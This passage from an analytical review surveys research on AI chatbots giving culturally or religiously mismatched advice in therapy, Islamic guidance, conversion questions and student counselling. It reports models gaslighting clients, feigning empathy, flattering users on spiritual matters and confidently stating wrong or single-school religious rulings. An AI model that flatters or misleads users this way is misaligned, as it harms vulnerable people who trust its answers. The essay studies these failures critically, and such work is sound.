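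Three licensed clinical psychologists then reviewed another 27 sessions. To create these, the researchers took published transcripts of clients talking to human peer counsellors and had a model write the counsellor's replies instead. The clients never saw the new replies, which spared them any risk but also means that nobody knows how they would have reacted.

From the 137 sessions, the researchers identified 15 kinds of ethical violation and matched them to professional codes such as APA's.

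| Theme | Violations |
|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Sticking rigidly to one method; dismissing the client's lived experience |
| Poor collaboration | Crowding out the client with long replies; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; "gaslighting", for example by wrongly suggesting that clients cause their own problems |
| Deceptive empathy | Using phrases such as "I understand"; posing as a companion |
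| Unfair discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias |
| Poor safety and crisis management | Leaving users who know too little to correct the model at greater risk; mishandling crises; failing to recognise limits and refer users on; abandoning users who raise sensitive topics |

One of the 27 reviewed sessions shows a clear value mismatch. A client from the Global South wrote that they had broken some rules, that their mother now knew everything, and that they were sad to see her hurt. The model replied that a person's worth does not depend on what someone else does or says, even someone they love and trust. One psychologist said the reply had "nothing to do with a client's culture, religion or their values".

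The reply might have helped someone whose mother had belittled them, but this client had not mentioned that. They believed they had done wrong and hurt someone. A counsellor who took that seriously might have asked what the rule was, whether the client still believed in it, and whether they could make amends. The model treated the mother's pain as a problem of the client's self-esteem. It is hard to say how badly it misread the situation, because the published extract is a single exchange, and the person "loved and trusted" may be someone the client had mentioned earlier.

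The peer counsellors saw something similar in their own sessions. In one, a user from the Global South was distressed because looking after themselves conflicted with their family's values. The model steered the conversation towards independence and personal boundaries, although the user was worried about their role in the family. One peer counsellor thought such replies could suggest to users that their values are unimportant. Iftikhar and colleagues classify this as cultural bias, meaning that the model puts Western values and habits of self-care above other practices.

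The researchers suggest that Western training text is responsible. Their findings point to another possible cause, the instruction to practise cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). The models applied the method mechanically, repeatedly labelling quite different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking". A model told to find and correct unhelpful thoughts may treat guilt about a parent as one of them, and an inexperienced human CBT counsellor might do the same. Giving the same transcripts to a model without the CBT instructions would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

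The evidence of religious bias involves warnings more than advice. Iftikhar and colleagues describe a user who wrote about feeling shame over a ritual in a minority faith. The messages triggered an automatic warning even though they broke none of the platform's rules. According to the peer counsellors, the systems stigmatised practices from minority religions as promoting extremism. The paper describes only this one interaction and doesn't name the faith or the ritual. The warning may also have come from a separate moderation filter, a possibility the paper raises for gender bias, where the system flagged accounts of abuse by women but not by men. Either way, a user who has just disclosed something shameful sees it flagged as dangerous, which can put them off asking for help even if the chatbot never gets a religious ruling wrong.

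The study was qualitative, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often. A violation would count as one of the 15 whether it appeared once or in every session. No clients judged the replies. The judgments of cultural fit came from the three psychologists, outside professionals who all lived in the same country and followed its ethical code. The study also does not show that human counsellors do better. In Brown University's *New study* (2025), an announcement of the research, Iftikhar says that human therapists are prone to the same failings but that professional boards can hold them to account.

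The models are also old. They ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Llama 3.2 and Claude 3, all released in 2024 or earlier, and today's models are far more capable. Some of the faults, such as forgetting what a client said earlier in the session, tend to become less common as models improve. There is less reason to expect more capable models to stop ranking self-worth above a mother's feelings, because that is a matter of priorities. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, the advice of three models from early 2026 still leaned towards personal choice, which offers some support for this. But the audit used single questions, and a model might do better over a whole session, once the client had said more.

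### Good advice for somebody else

Therapists in another study had a more basic complaint, that chatbots give advice before they know enough. For *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (2025), Scholich, Barr and colleagues wrote two scripts, each with five or six messages from an imaginary user. In one, the user was caught between a girlfriend and disapproving parents, and the researchers left the family's culture ambiguous. In the other, the user described depression and social anxiety, then suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists wrote their own replies, then read replies from the May 2024 versions of ChatGPT, Pi and Replika without knowing which chatbot had written which.

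The researchers also counted what therapists and chatbots did in their replies.

| Average across the scripts | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Affirming remarks | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassuring remarks | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Words | 393 | 1,415 |

The therapists praised the chatbots' warmth, and several thought the replies sounded much like a therapist's. But many noticed that the chatbots did not ask about the user's background or relationship with the family. One therapist complained that there was no way to tell whether the user had met the girlfriend the night before or three years earlier. A limitation of the test is that the user's next message was the same whatever the chatbot replied, so a good question never got an answer.

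One therapist objected to Replika's advice on the family dispute because in some traditional families the father's word is final. The therapist gave the example of an Asian family, where arguing or reasoning with the father is not an option. A client from such a home would conclude that the adviser did not understand the situation, and might stop talking.

Another therapist, commenting on the same Replika conversation, called the chatbot's suggestions great and would only have rephrased them as questions, such as whether the user had considered telling the family what made the girlfriend such a good match. Both therapists could be right. In a family that talks things through, praising the girlfriend is a sensible way to begin. If the father has already decided, praising her is defiance, and the user may end up worse off. Even if calm explanation works in most families, the user can't infer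 from that how their own family would react.

There is some evidence that such preferences differ between countries. *Recentring young people in AI for mental health support* (Sangha, Partridge and Raeside, 2026) describes a study in which chatbot users from Indonesia, India, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand preferred solutions that promote family harmony, while users from Canada, Britain and the United States expressed themselves more directly and looked for solutions. But these are averages, and the script never said that the user was Asian, so a chatbot that assumed nobody could argue with the user's father would risk a stereotype mismatch.

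Advice can clash with a user's religion even when the question seems to have nothing to do with religion. In *When AI feels more human* (Armagan-Bogatekin, 2026), 33 Turkish adults who also spoke English talked to ChatGPT for about five minutes in each language and then gave an interview. They asked in Turkish how to cope with deadline stress and in English how to stay motivated. One participant said that ChatGPT's Western sources did not fit with Islam. It suggested meditation and breathing exercises where Muslims would speak of *namaz*, the ritual prayer, and at that point its advice no longer mattered to the participant.

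Meditation and breathing exercises are sensible suggestions for stress, and they presumably calm devout Muslims as well as anyone else. But they only help people who use them, and this participant had lost interest. They also can't replace *namaz*. Observant Muslims pray because they believe that God requires it, so a person who meditated instead would be calmer but would still have missed a prayer.

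ChatGPT could hardly have known this from the set question, which said nothing about religion. The participant accepted that it needed some context first.

Writing in Turkish did not supply that context, since this participant received the same suggestions in both languages. Across all the interviews, the researchers coded 119 remarks about feeling an emotional connection in Turkish and 29 in English. Remarks that ChatGPT seemed intelligent were more common for English, with 159 compared to 46 for Turkish. These counts are weak evidence about the effect of language because the Turkish conversation always came first and covered a different subject. Still, they suggest that users can feel close to a chatbot in their own language without getting advice that fits their lives any better.

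### Why some people still prefer a chatbot

The same distance from the user's family can be an attraction. A chatbot will not gossip to relatives, and where people look down on anyone who sees a therapist, a private conversation on a phone may be the only kind available. *Communication Errors in Human–Chatbot Interactions* (Al-Otaibi, Alotaibi and Alsalmi, 2025), a study of mental health support in Arabic, argues that chatbots can be an alternative for people who avoid in-person help because of stigma or worries about privacy.

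*AI Use for Mental Health Information and Professional Psychological Help-Seeking Intentions* (Alissa, 2026) cites a study of 270 regular ChatGPT users in 29 countries. They named free expression, easy access and quick answers among the benefits of ChatGPT, but complained of limited personalisation.

Alissa's own survey covered 134 Saudi women, mostly students, whom she recruited through social media in late 2025. If they had a serious emotional problem, 47% said they would be likely to turn to AI, compared with 40% for a general practitioner. More would be likely to turn to a close friend (63%), a relative (57%) or a mental health specialist (53%), so on the whole these women were not avoiding their families in favour of AI.

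Stigma was also not the main obstacle to professional help. About 27% of the women mentioned stigma or embarrassment, while 65% preferred to deal with problems alone and 63% thought their problem was not serious enough. The women used AI most to look up information and least for emotional support or reassurance. A chatbot may have given some of the women who mentioned stigma an outlet they lacked, but Alissa did not test whether AI helped anyone overcome stigma.

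Women who used AI more were less likely to intend to see a professional (r = −0.45). Chatbots may draw people away from care, or people who were never going to see a professional may use chatbots instead. In the second case, chatbots may be helping people who would otherwise have had no help. A survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish the two, and Alissa's calculation did not adjust for age or distress.

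Al-Otaibi and colleagues review mixed results from other Arab settings. In a study of 512 students in Saudi institutions, those who received emotional support from ChatGPT had better mental health than those who saw human counsellors. If the students chose their own source of support, the more troubled ones may have gone to the counsellors, which could explain the difference. In a survey of 210 counselling and mental health students at a Jordanian university, 68.1% agreed that ChatGPT's answers did not suit Arab society, customs and traditions. The two findings are compatible, since a person may feel better after confiding in a chatbot and still ignore its suggestions.

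Where suitable services are not available, Standard 2.01(d) of the APA's code lets psychologists with closely related training help people who would otherwise go without, if they make a reasonable effort to acquire the competence they lack. For a chatbot talking to someone about their family, the obvious equivalent is to ask questions, but the chatbots that Scholich and colleagues tested asked for more detail about half as often as the therapists did.

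## What goes wrong when people ask AI about religious duties?

Scholars can often check an answer about a religious duty against texts and long-standing rulings, which isn't possible with advice about an overbearing mother. The best evidence concerns Islam. Sunni Muslims, who make up most of the world's Muslims, have four main schools of law (Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali), and Shia Muslims have their own scholarship. The schools differ on inheritance, contracts, family law and some points of daily practice, so an answer can be right for one Muslim but a framework mismatch for another who follows a different school.

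### Sixty questions and four scholars

In *Context-Dependent Alignment Failures in AI-Generated Religious Guidance*, Alam, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) examined questions that 60 Muslim Americans had put to ChatGPT. The users rated the answers to their own questions, and then four experts with formal training in Islamic scholarship rated the same answers. Experts sorted the questions into three groups only after these ratings were complete.

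Neutral questions were requests for information, such as whether Islam forbids belief in horoscopes. Taboo questions were also requests for information, but on matters people may hesitate to raise with an imam, such as whether fasting has any point for someone who does not pray five times a day. Vulnerable questions revealed distress or high personal stakes. In one, a person with urinary incontinence felt disgusting and feared that God was angry.

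| | Neutral | Taboo | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 19 | 18 | 23 |
| Expert ratings of "accurate" | 92% | 71% | 53% |
| Expert ratings of "complete" | 84% | 57% | 40% |
| Expert ratings of "clear" | 89% | 75% | 60% |
| Answers the user wanted improved | 37% | 33% | 26% |
| Answers at least two experts wanted improved | 42% | 78% | 87% |

The paper's text gives 18 neutral and 19 taboo questions, but its percentages and its table of participants only match 19 neutral and 18 taboo questions. It also describes two out of four experts, which is half, as a "majority".

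The difference in the experts' results is hard to attribute to chance. At least two experts wanted changes to 20 of the 23 answers to vulnerable questions, but to only 8 of the 19 answers to neutral ones. Alam and colleagues say that users showed the reverse pattern, but the proportions of dissatisfied users were not very different (6 of 23 for vulnerable questions and 7 of 19 for neutral ones), and different people rated different answers. It is safer to say that users were about equally satisfied with the answers to both kinds of question.

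Users also missed errors in ChatGPT's answers to ordinary questions about worship. One asked for the words of *istikhara*, a prayer for guidance before a decision, and planned to recite the Arabic text ChatGPT gave. That text switched between two traditional versions mid-sentence. Another asked about praying after the dawn prayer, and ChatGPT did not mention that Islamic law prohibits voluntary prayer for a short time while the sun is rising. A third asked how to tell when her period had ended so that she could pray again. She praised the answer as clear and comprehensive, but it gave only one legal school's view and made false claims about purification.

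### Taking the emotion out of the question

Answers to vulnerable questions may be worse because emotional language impairs the model's performance, or because people in distress ask harder questions. Alam and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations. They took 264 questions from anonymous or throwaway accounts on the discussion site Reddit and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-5. For each of the 212 taboo or vulnerable questions, they also wrote a neutral version that kept the religious issue but dropped the personal disclosures and emotional language. An LLM judge scored the answers to both versions.

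With the neutral wording, the judge rated 80% of answers accurate, up from 68%, and the share needing improvement fell from 77% to 65%. The neutral version got the better answer for 90 of the 128 vulnerable questions and the original for 24, with the rest tied. The effect was weaker for the 84 taboo questions, where the neutral version got the better answer for 48 and the original for 25.

Two of the experts also reviewed answers to a sample of the Reddit questions without knowing how the wording had been varied. They rated the answers to neutral versions only marginally higher and in many cases found neither answer acceptable, so a distressed user who learned to word questions neutrally would still get a poor answer most of the time.

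Removing emotion may not explain even the modest improvement. One user in the study had left Islam, come back, drunk alcohol and then heard from friends that God would not accept their prayers for 40 days. The user wanted to know how to get through those days. A neutral version of the question might ask only whether the 40-day rule is true, which is easier to answer. The judge also had instructions to mark down irrelevant information and may have counted words of comfort as irrelevant.

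The judge agreed moderately well with the experts on which of the original 60 answers needed work (Cohen's kappa between 0.56 and 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But it was instructed to act as a traditional scholar of orthodox Sunni Islam and avoid "modernist" interpretations, and some of the questions came from the forum r/ProgressiveIslam. An answer that suited someone posting there could fail only because the judge applied a standard that person had already rejected.

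### An abortion and a dog

One user in the original group asked whether, as a Muslim, she could have an abortion without telling her husband. ChatGPT replied that abortion is permissible for any reason in the first 120 days of pregnancy and that Islam does not explicitly require her to tell him. She liked the answer, writing that it was gentle and did not pressure or shame her.

According to the experts, the 120-day rule comes from a particular school and is not a consensus. ChatGPT also left out the rights that Islamic law gives spouses in matters of reproduction. If she follows the school with the 120-day rule, that part of the answer was roughly right for her. But nothing in the answer would have prompted her to check, so if she follows a stricter school, she could end a pregnancy at 14 weeks believing that her religion allows it, and later find out that the scholars she trusts disagree.

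In the case of Kohli's client in Toronto, the problem was misplaced priorities rather than inaccurate facts. In this case, the priorities suited the user, who was glad to hear that the decision was hers, but the account of her religion was misleading. ChatGPT could have explained just as gently that the schools disagree, asked which one she follows, and mentioned the husband's claims. It might also have asked whether she felt safe telling him, since some women have good reason not to.

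Another user asked what to do after a dog's saliva had touched their hand. They had learned to wash the hand seven times. ChatGPT told them to wash it once and repeat *wudu*, the ritual washing before prayer. Several experts said the user's original belief was closer to the established rulings.

One expert explained that ChatGPT's answer followed a single school, and that repeating *wudu* was wrong in most schools because a dog's saliva does not invalidate it. The unnecessary *wudu* takes only a couple of minutes. Washing only once matters more to someone whose school requires seven washes, because by their own rules they would be praying with an impurity on their hand. The user was confused but accepted ChatGPT's answer, concluding that "my information before must have been wrong".

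Another user thought ChatGPT must be wrong when it said that a woman may sometimes lead a man in prayer. ChatGPT had cited a historical report that the experts considered weak or misread. The user still came away "confused and shaken up", and ChatGPT made more inaccurate claims in response to a follow-up question.

### Whose standard should count?

One user asked ChatGPT whether she had to wear hijab, the head covering, and added that she didn't know how to think or feel about it. ChatGPT emphasised personal choice and suggested that scholars disagree. She found this comforting and said it was exactly what she had needed. The experts called the answer inaccurate because classical Islamic law treats hijab as an obligation, and one said ChatGPT had watered it down to be sensitive.

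The scholars have a good case. She asked what Islam requires, and the positions of the classical schools are a matter of record. Her satisfaction is also poor evidence that the answer was good, since many users praised answers with serious mistakes. Anthropic found sycophancy in Claude's conversations about spirituality, which is another reason for caution. Mikros, a professor at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, adds that an imam or priest is accountable to a tradition, a community and the person they advised, while a chatbot offers a disclaimer instead.

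An AI system can defer to scholars without issuing rulings itself. *JaleesBench* (2026), which tests AI systems as spiritual companions for Muslims, includes instructions that forbid a model to give a definitive ruling where scholars genuinely disagree. The model must acknowledge the disagreement and refer the user to a qualified scholar who can hear the full circumstances.

The case for the user's own judgement starts with the second half of her question, where she said she did not know how to feel about hijab. Simply stating the obligation would not have helped her with that, and it might have ended the conversation. Four scholars also cannot speak for every Muslim. Of the 23 people who asked vulnerable questions, four described themselves as only culturally observant. Some Muslims study the texts and reach conclusions that traditional scholars reject, and they are entitled to do so without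 a chatbot telling them that they have misunderstood their own religion.

Someone who accepts a chatbot's answer may not be using their own judgement. Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion interviewed in *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026), says that the internet allowed believers to search, compare and interpret for themselves, and that with chatbots they are handing some of that work over again. The user with the dog dropped a belief because the chatbot's answer sounded certain, without weighing one ruling against another.

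I would use the scholars' standard to judge whether an answer describes the tradition correctly, and leave the user to decide what to do about it. ChatGPT could have said that the classical schools consider hijab obligatory and that some Muslims today dispute this, and asked the user what was troubling her. Some scholars would still object that a religious adviser should encourage people to meet their obligations. This objection is part of a wider disagreement about how far advice should defer to a culture.

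### Advice that puts happiness first

Evangelical Christians make a complaint similar to Kohli's. The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical network, describes a woman who had missed a few Sunday services. When people at church began asking where she had been, she asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek how to stand up to them in such a "toxic environment". DeepSeek told her that she was "David in the wilderness", not a deserter, and suggested she calmly tell anyone who asked that she was working through some lessons from God and would be back when she had finished.

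The article accepts that safety, boundaries, happiness and autonomy are reasonable concerns but objects to treating them as the highest ones. A chatbot tells an unhappy wife to put her own happiness first, whereas a Christian adviser would ask whether she is being faithful and doing her duty before God. The article also criticises chatbots for seldom asking users about their own sins and for tending to treat church authority as oppression.

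This is a clear account of a value mismatch, but the evidence is one conversation and some invented examples. The woman had also called her church toxic before DeepSeek replied. The article acknowledges this problem, warning that a chatbot tends to adopt whatever conclusion the question contains and has only the user's side of the story. It recommends consulting mature pastors, which would probably have served this woman well but is riskier for someone whose complaint is about the pastor.

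Mikros reports a similar complaint from Kuwait. In a widely shared video, an education expert asked an AI assistant about difficult marital problems, and it kept recommending divorce even after it was given arguments from Islamic teaching. Mikros does not provide the prompts or name the assistant, and accepts that divorce is sometimes the right answer.

### Leaving religion out

Two papers from May 2026 were more systematic. Both came from a group of religious and research universities led by Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. One of them, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026), examined whether models mention religion at all when someone asks for help with an everyday problem.

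Researchers gave 27 models 150 questions about matters such as grief, forgiveness, marriage and honesty. Most came from real ChatGPT conversations, and none mentioned religion. An LLM judge checked each answer for any reference to a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader, and found one in only 8.4% of answers on average. Separately, 1,125 Americans each rated ten questions from a larger pool of 343 on whether they would expect a religious reference in the answer. The average rating was about 3, or "maybe", on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes").

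The gap between people and models is smaller than it looks. Wingate and colleagues built the final test from the 150 questions with the largest mismatch, which guaranteed a large gap. The survey also asked about a conversation between two ordinary people, and someone who expects a friend to mention prayer may not expect it from a chatbot. One of the 150 questions was how old the universe is, and GPT-5.4 sensibly answered about 13.8 billion years.

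The paper concludes that models mention religion more readily for abstract questions than for practical troubles, but it is inconsistent about grief. Its abstract and discussion list grief among the subjects where models rarely mention religion, while its results section lists it among those where they mention it more often. The finding that models rarely mention religion overall is more reliable.

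Some of the questions came from Jewish contributors, who asked about dress codes at work, whom to marry and how to cope with a death. Leaving religion out of the answers can matter. An observant Jewish man whose employer bans hats could get good advice on office politics that ignores his religious reasons for covering his head. But a model that assumed every user with a Jewish name was observant would create a stereotype mismatch. Wingate and colleagues suggest offering religious support as one possibility, or asking whether the user wants it.

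Mentioning religion is also no guarantee of suitable advice. DeepSeek's reply about David in the wilderness would have earned full credit on this test.

### Changing religion

The other paper, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), tested how models respond to someone considering conversion. A simulated user said they had belonged to one religion all their life, felt drawn to another and wanted the model's thoughts. The test covered all 182 possible moves between 14 religious positions, including atheism and agnosticism. Twenty models responded to each, giving 3,640 answers, which GPT-5.4 rated from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). On a sample of 28 answers, its ratings agreed closely with those of six people.

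The researchers then calculated a preference for each religion:

preference = average rating for joining it − average rating for leaving it

A model that encouraged every move between religions equally would score zero for every religion. On average across the models, Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism scored highest, and Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism scored lowest. The odds that a model would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses and 103% higher for atheists than for Catholics.

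The models behind these averages differed widely. Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models disfavoured Buddhism, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured it, so Buddhism looks neutral overall. Anthropic's models tended to discourage conversion of any kind, while the others tended to encourage it. A Catholic drawn to Buddhism might therefore get quite different advice depending on which app they used. Israelsen and colleagues suspect that these differences come from training after the initial text-learning stage, because they doubt that the text alone would produce them.

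The researchers say that unequal encouragement is not necessarily bias. Some religions do not accept converts, and some are hard to leave. When a lifelong Jew considered joining the Jehovah's Witnesses, Claude warned that former members describe leaving as psychologically very difficult, as a worried friend might. The study can't show whether a warning is justified or prejudiced, and the researchers did not test whether any of these answers would change a person's mind.

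Gemini's advice to a Hindu drawn to the Bahá'í Faith is harder to defend. The user asked for the model's thoughts, and Gemini called the move "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past". The answer presented one side's theology as fact. It is close to how Bahá'ís see the relationship between religions, but many Hindu parents would see it differently.

### Chatbots built for one faith

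Some developers respond by building chatbots for a single religion, and there seems to be demand for them. *Does AI rebuild authority or dissolve it?* (Koru, 2026) shows that Google searches in Turkey for "caiz mi" ("is it religiously permitted?") rose from the mid-2000s and have declined in the 2020s. Koru guesses that people are taking these questions to chatbots instead, though the search figures alone cannot confirm it.

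*Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys chatbots that give Islamic guidance. Most follow Sunni thought, but one, WisQu, is explicitly Shia. According to the survey, they make religious knowledge cheaper and easier to reach, but they also reduce complex traditions to simple answers and give guidance resembling a fatwa, a scholar's ruling, outside the institutions that normally issue one.

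Raza Merchant built another Shia chatbot, hyder.ai, because general-purpose systems had plenty of information about Islam but often lacked the context to answer a Shia Muslim accurately. Merchant told Brown that hyder.ai is meant to point out where rulings differ and identify the relevant scholarly position. Brown reports no test of how well it does this. A fair test would need Shia reviewers, since the LLM judge that Alam and colleagues used could mark a correct Shia answer as wrong.

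A specialised chatbot is less likely to apply the wrong religious framework to users who share its own. It also gives its developer considerable religious authority, because the developer chooses which scholars and texts it relies on. Helland asks whether that choice will shape how users understand their own faith. If a Shia user follows a scholar outside the collection, hyder.ai could mislead them more easily than ChatGPT could, because they have more reason to trust hyder.ai.

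General-purpose models could do much of the same work if they reliably followed the school a user named. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) provides 960 questions and answers for checking this, covering the four Sunni schools in English and Arabic. It also examines whether models decline to answer when they should.

### Companies consult religious groups

AI companies have started asking religious leaders for help. In late March 2026, Anthropic invited about 15 Christian leaders to its headquarters for two days. *Anthropic asks Catholic voices to weigh in* (Bryan, 2026) reports that they discussed how Claude should respond to users in emotional distress. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports a second meeting in late April with participants from traditions including Judaism, Hinduism, Sikhism, Mormonism and Greek Orthodoxy. Around the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic attended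 a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York, which an interfaith organisation from Geneva arranged (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In October, *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics* (Ramesh, 2026) reported a further consultation.

By May, Anthropic had spoken to people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026). The company says it does not want to align Claude with any one tradition's worldview and is mainly interested in how good character forms. It does not list the groups. Scientific American's list, which may be incomplete, includes no Muslims or Buddhists.

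Some critics suspect that companies are using religion's good reputation to improve their own. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist who took part in the March meetings, told Scientific American that Anthropic seemed sincere, but that participants wondered what would happen to the information the company now had.

A deeper objection is that such meetings favour some religions regardless of who attends. Fauria (2026), in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*, quotes the anthropologist Webb Keane, who argues that companies treat religion as a rule book from which they can extract moral principles. That idea fits religions based on scripture, in practice mostly Judaism, Christianity and Islam, but distorts traditions whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics. The historian of religion Tomoko Masuzawa adds that people who practised what we now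 call Hinduism and Buddhism did not think of them as clearly bounded religions until European scholars arrived. A company that invites one representative of each is therefore using those scholars' categories.

Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar on Meta's Oversight Board, worries that after the meetings a model will mix the traditions together and lose what was distinctive about each. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a weighted average of humanity's moral views. An average can be useless for religious duties. For example, if one school requires a single wash after contact with a dog and another requires seven, telling a believer to wash four times doesn't help.

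The consultations also do not address most of the errors that Alam's experts found. Lessons about good character might make Claude more willing to admit doubt or ask which school a user follows, but they would not teach it the schools' rulings. Anthropic's post describes one practical result, a tool that reminds Claude of its ethical commitments during a task, which reduced misaligned behaviour in internal tests. The post reports no change in Claude's advice to believers.

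## What goes wrong when AI advises students?

Other people often have a stake in students' decisions. Parents may be paying for the degree, and schools answer to parents for what they teach. AI systems help students choose courses and careers, give pastoral advice (the help with family, friends and feelings that a tutor or school counsellor might offer), and explain morally contested subjects. Most of the research is about courses and careers, and much of it measures whether advice is local or fair rather than whether it suits a student's values.

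### Choosing where to study

An AI giving course advice would mismatch a student's values if it put the student's own interests first when the student gives more weight to the family's wishes or income, or the other way round. This could happen in Jeripity Venkata's dilemma, where a student hates a degree their parents borrowed money for. Research on university recommendations has mostly examined the simpler question of whether models recommend universities outside a few Western countries at all.

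Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, invented 360 final-year students by combining 40 nationalities, three genders and three levels of wealth. Each student asked for three master's programmes where they had a good chance of acceptance. The researchers sent each request ten times to each of three small open models (Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral), for a total of 10,800 queries. Between 52% and 80% of the recommendations were for universities in the United States or Britain, which have about 19% of the 1,503 universities in the world ranking the researchers used. Gemma named only 96 different universities, in 22 countries.

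Shailya and colleagues also scored how well each model covered each country:

country score = √(share of the country's universities named, adjusted for the country's size × reputation of those named)

India scored zero with all three models. The paper calls the country invisible, which is slightly too strong, because Llama did name one of the 46 Indian universities in the ranking. That university's reputation score was zero, and multiplying by it made India's overall score zero. Asking for "regionally accessible" universities left India and Brazil at zero and removed Germany, Italy and Japan from Llama's results.

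It is less clear that the tilt conflicts with students' values. According to the paper, many people in developing countries believe that foreign degrees are better and lead to better jobs. A family in Chennai that has saved for years to send a daughter to Manchester would be happy with a list of British universities. The same list is useless to a student who has to stay near a sick parent, but none of the invented students mentioned such a constraint. A clearer problem is that the advice can be impractical. When the prompt gave only a nationality, Gemma's most frequent suggestion for Nigerian, Indian and Chinese students alike was Oxford, where few applicants have a good chance of acceptance.

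Some of the results look more like stereotype mismatches. Women and transgender students who said they had an engineering background still received many suggestions to study social policy. The universities Mistral recommended to poorer students had an average reputation score of 0.57 out of 1, compared with 0.96 for those it recommended to rich students. This could be a sensible way to save money, but it could also steer a good student away from a university that offers scholarships.

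All three models were small even for 2024, and larger ones probably know more Indian universities.

### Careers in another labour market

Career advice can clash with a student's values by treating a job as a means of personal advancement when the student mainly wants to support relatives or be useful at home. It can also assume the wrong labour market, which is closer to a framework mismatch than a clash of values.

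Eze, Lunn and Berhane (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance*, looked for both problems. In April 2025 they asked six models what students applying for computing jobs in each of ten African countries needed to know and how they should prepare. They checked the 60 answers for four kinds of local reference: to the country's technology industry, its languages or culture, its national policies, and its institutions. The models supplied 85 of a possible 240 references (35.4%). Llama 3 did best with 67.5%, and Mistral supplied none. The paper gives two counts of answers with no local reference, 15 and 32, but only 15 is consistent with its other totals.

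Much of the advice assumed a Western job market. ChatGPT suggested that Egyptian students get certificates from Amazon or Google, without mentioning that the exams are expensive and that many African countries have few test centres. Gemini and DeepSeek told Nigerian students to network on LinkedIn, but Eze and colleagues cite research showing that people in many African economies more often find work through personal referrals and community contacts. Some answers fit local conditions better, such as Llama's advice that Kenyan students learn about M-Pesa, the mobile payment system that much of the country uses.

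The evidence for a value mismatch is weaker. Eze and colleagues contrast the models' individualism with Ubuntu, an African philosophy often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". They argue that advice to promote oneself may fit badly in workplaces that value trust and contribution to the community. This is plausible, but their four indicators count local facts, and they did not ask African students or employers to judge the answers. They acknowledge that Ubuntu is one tradition among many, and their ten countries include Egypt, Tunisia and Morocco. An ambitious graduate in Lagos may also want the certificate that ChatGPT recommends, to work remotely for a foreign company.

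The heavy emphasis on AI in the answers is also weak evidence of how the models give career advice in general, because the prompt was about which "LLM skills or competencies" students needed.

South African students have made a similar complaint. Nosipho Mavuso ran focus groups with 180 IT undergraduates at Walter Sisulu University, according to Nelson Mandela University's *Change the world* (2026). Some had enrolled in IT only because no other course would accept them. The students said that generic online career tools ignored what they could afford and how much opportunities differ between regions. They did not want American or European systems to suggest careers that don't exist in their provinces. These complaints covered more than chatbots, and were about money and jobs more than values.

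An AI's Western assumptions can help students who move to a Western country. *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (2026) found that students turned to AI partly because their families didn't know how things work in the U.S. A father who has only filed taxes in his own country, for example, can't help much with an American tax return.

### Models in the role of school counsellor

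The largest study of AI and student counselling measures something else, whether models rate students differently because of a label. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, told six models to act as a school counsellor with 15 years' experience. The models read 900 short descriptions of students and answered multiple-choice questions about them, such as which kind of college to recommend. Each answer gave a score from 1 to 4. The researchers repeated every description with 14 labels, including "low-income" and "immigrant", and once with no label, for a total of 243,000 answers. They calculated

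bias = average score with the label − average score for "a student"

Adamczyk and colleagues compared 756 combinations of group, counselling context and level of detail, and 111 (14.7%) showed a statistically significant bias. The largest differences involved wealth. When the models were given only the label, low-income students scored 0.59 below the unlabelled student in planning for life after school, and affluent students scored 0.39 above. The average size of the bias was 0.19 with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete figures such as grades and attendance. GPT-5.2 was the least biased model, while DeepSeek Reasoner stayed biased even when given the figures.

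These are unequal ratings of students rather than clashes of values, so they are only indirect evidence about culturally incongruent advice. The descriptions were also based on American schools.

The results most closely related to culture come from questions about meetings with parents, which covered parental engagement and the student's potential and work ethic. When the models were given only a label, they rated Asian students about half a point higher than the unlabelled student. A counsellor who assumes that an Asian pupil works hard and has devoted parents may overlook a struggling pupil who has neither advantage.

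Grades and attendance bear directly on academic potential, so a model that has them has less reason to guess from a label. The study didn't test whether knowing more about a student's family, such as the parents' hopes, would also help a model give more suitable advice.

### Pastoral advice

A pupil might tell a chatbot that their mother has been reading their messages. If the whole family, including the pupil, thinks children should have no secrets from their parents, advice that starts from the pupil's right to privacy would be a value mismatch.

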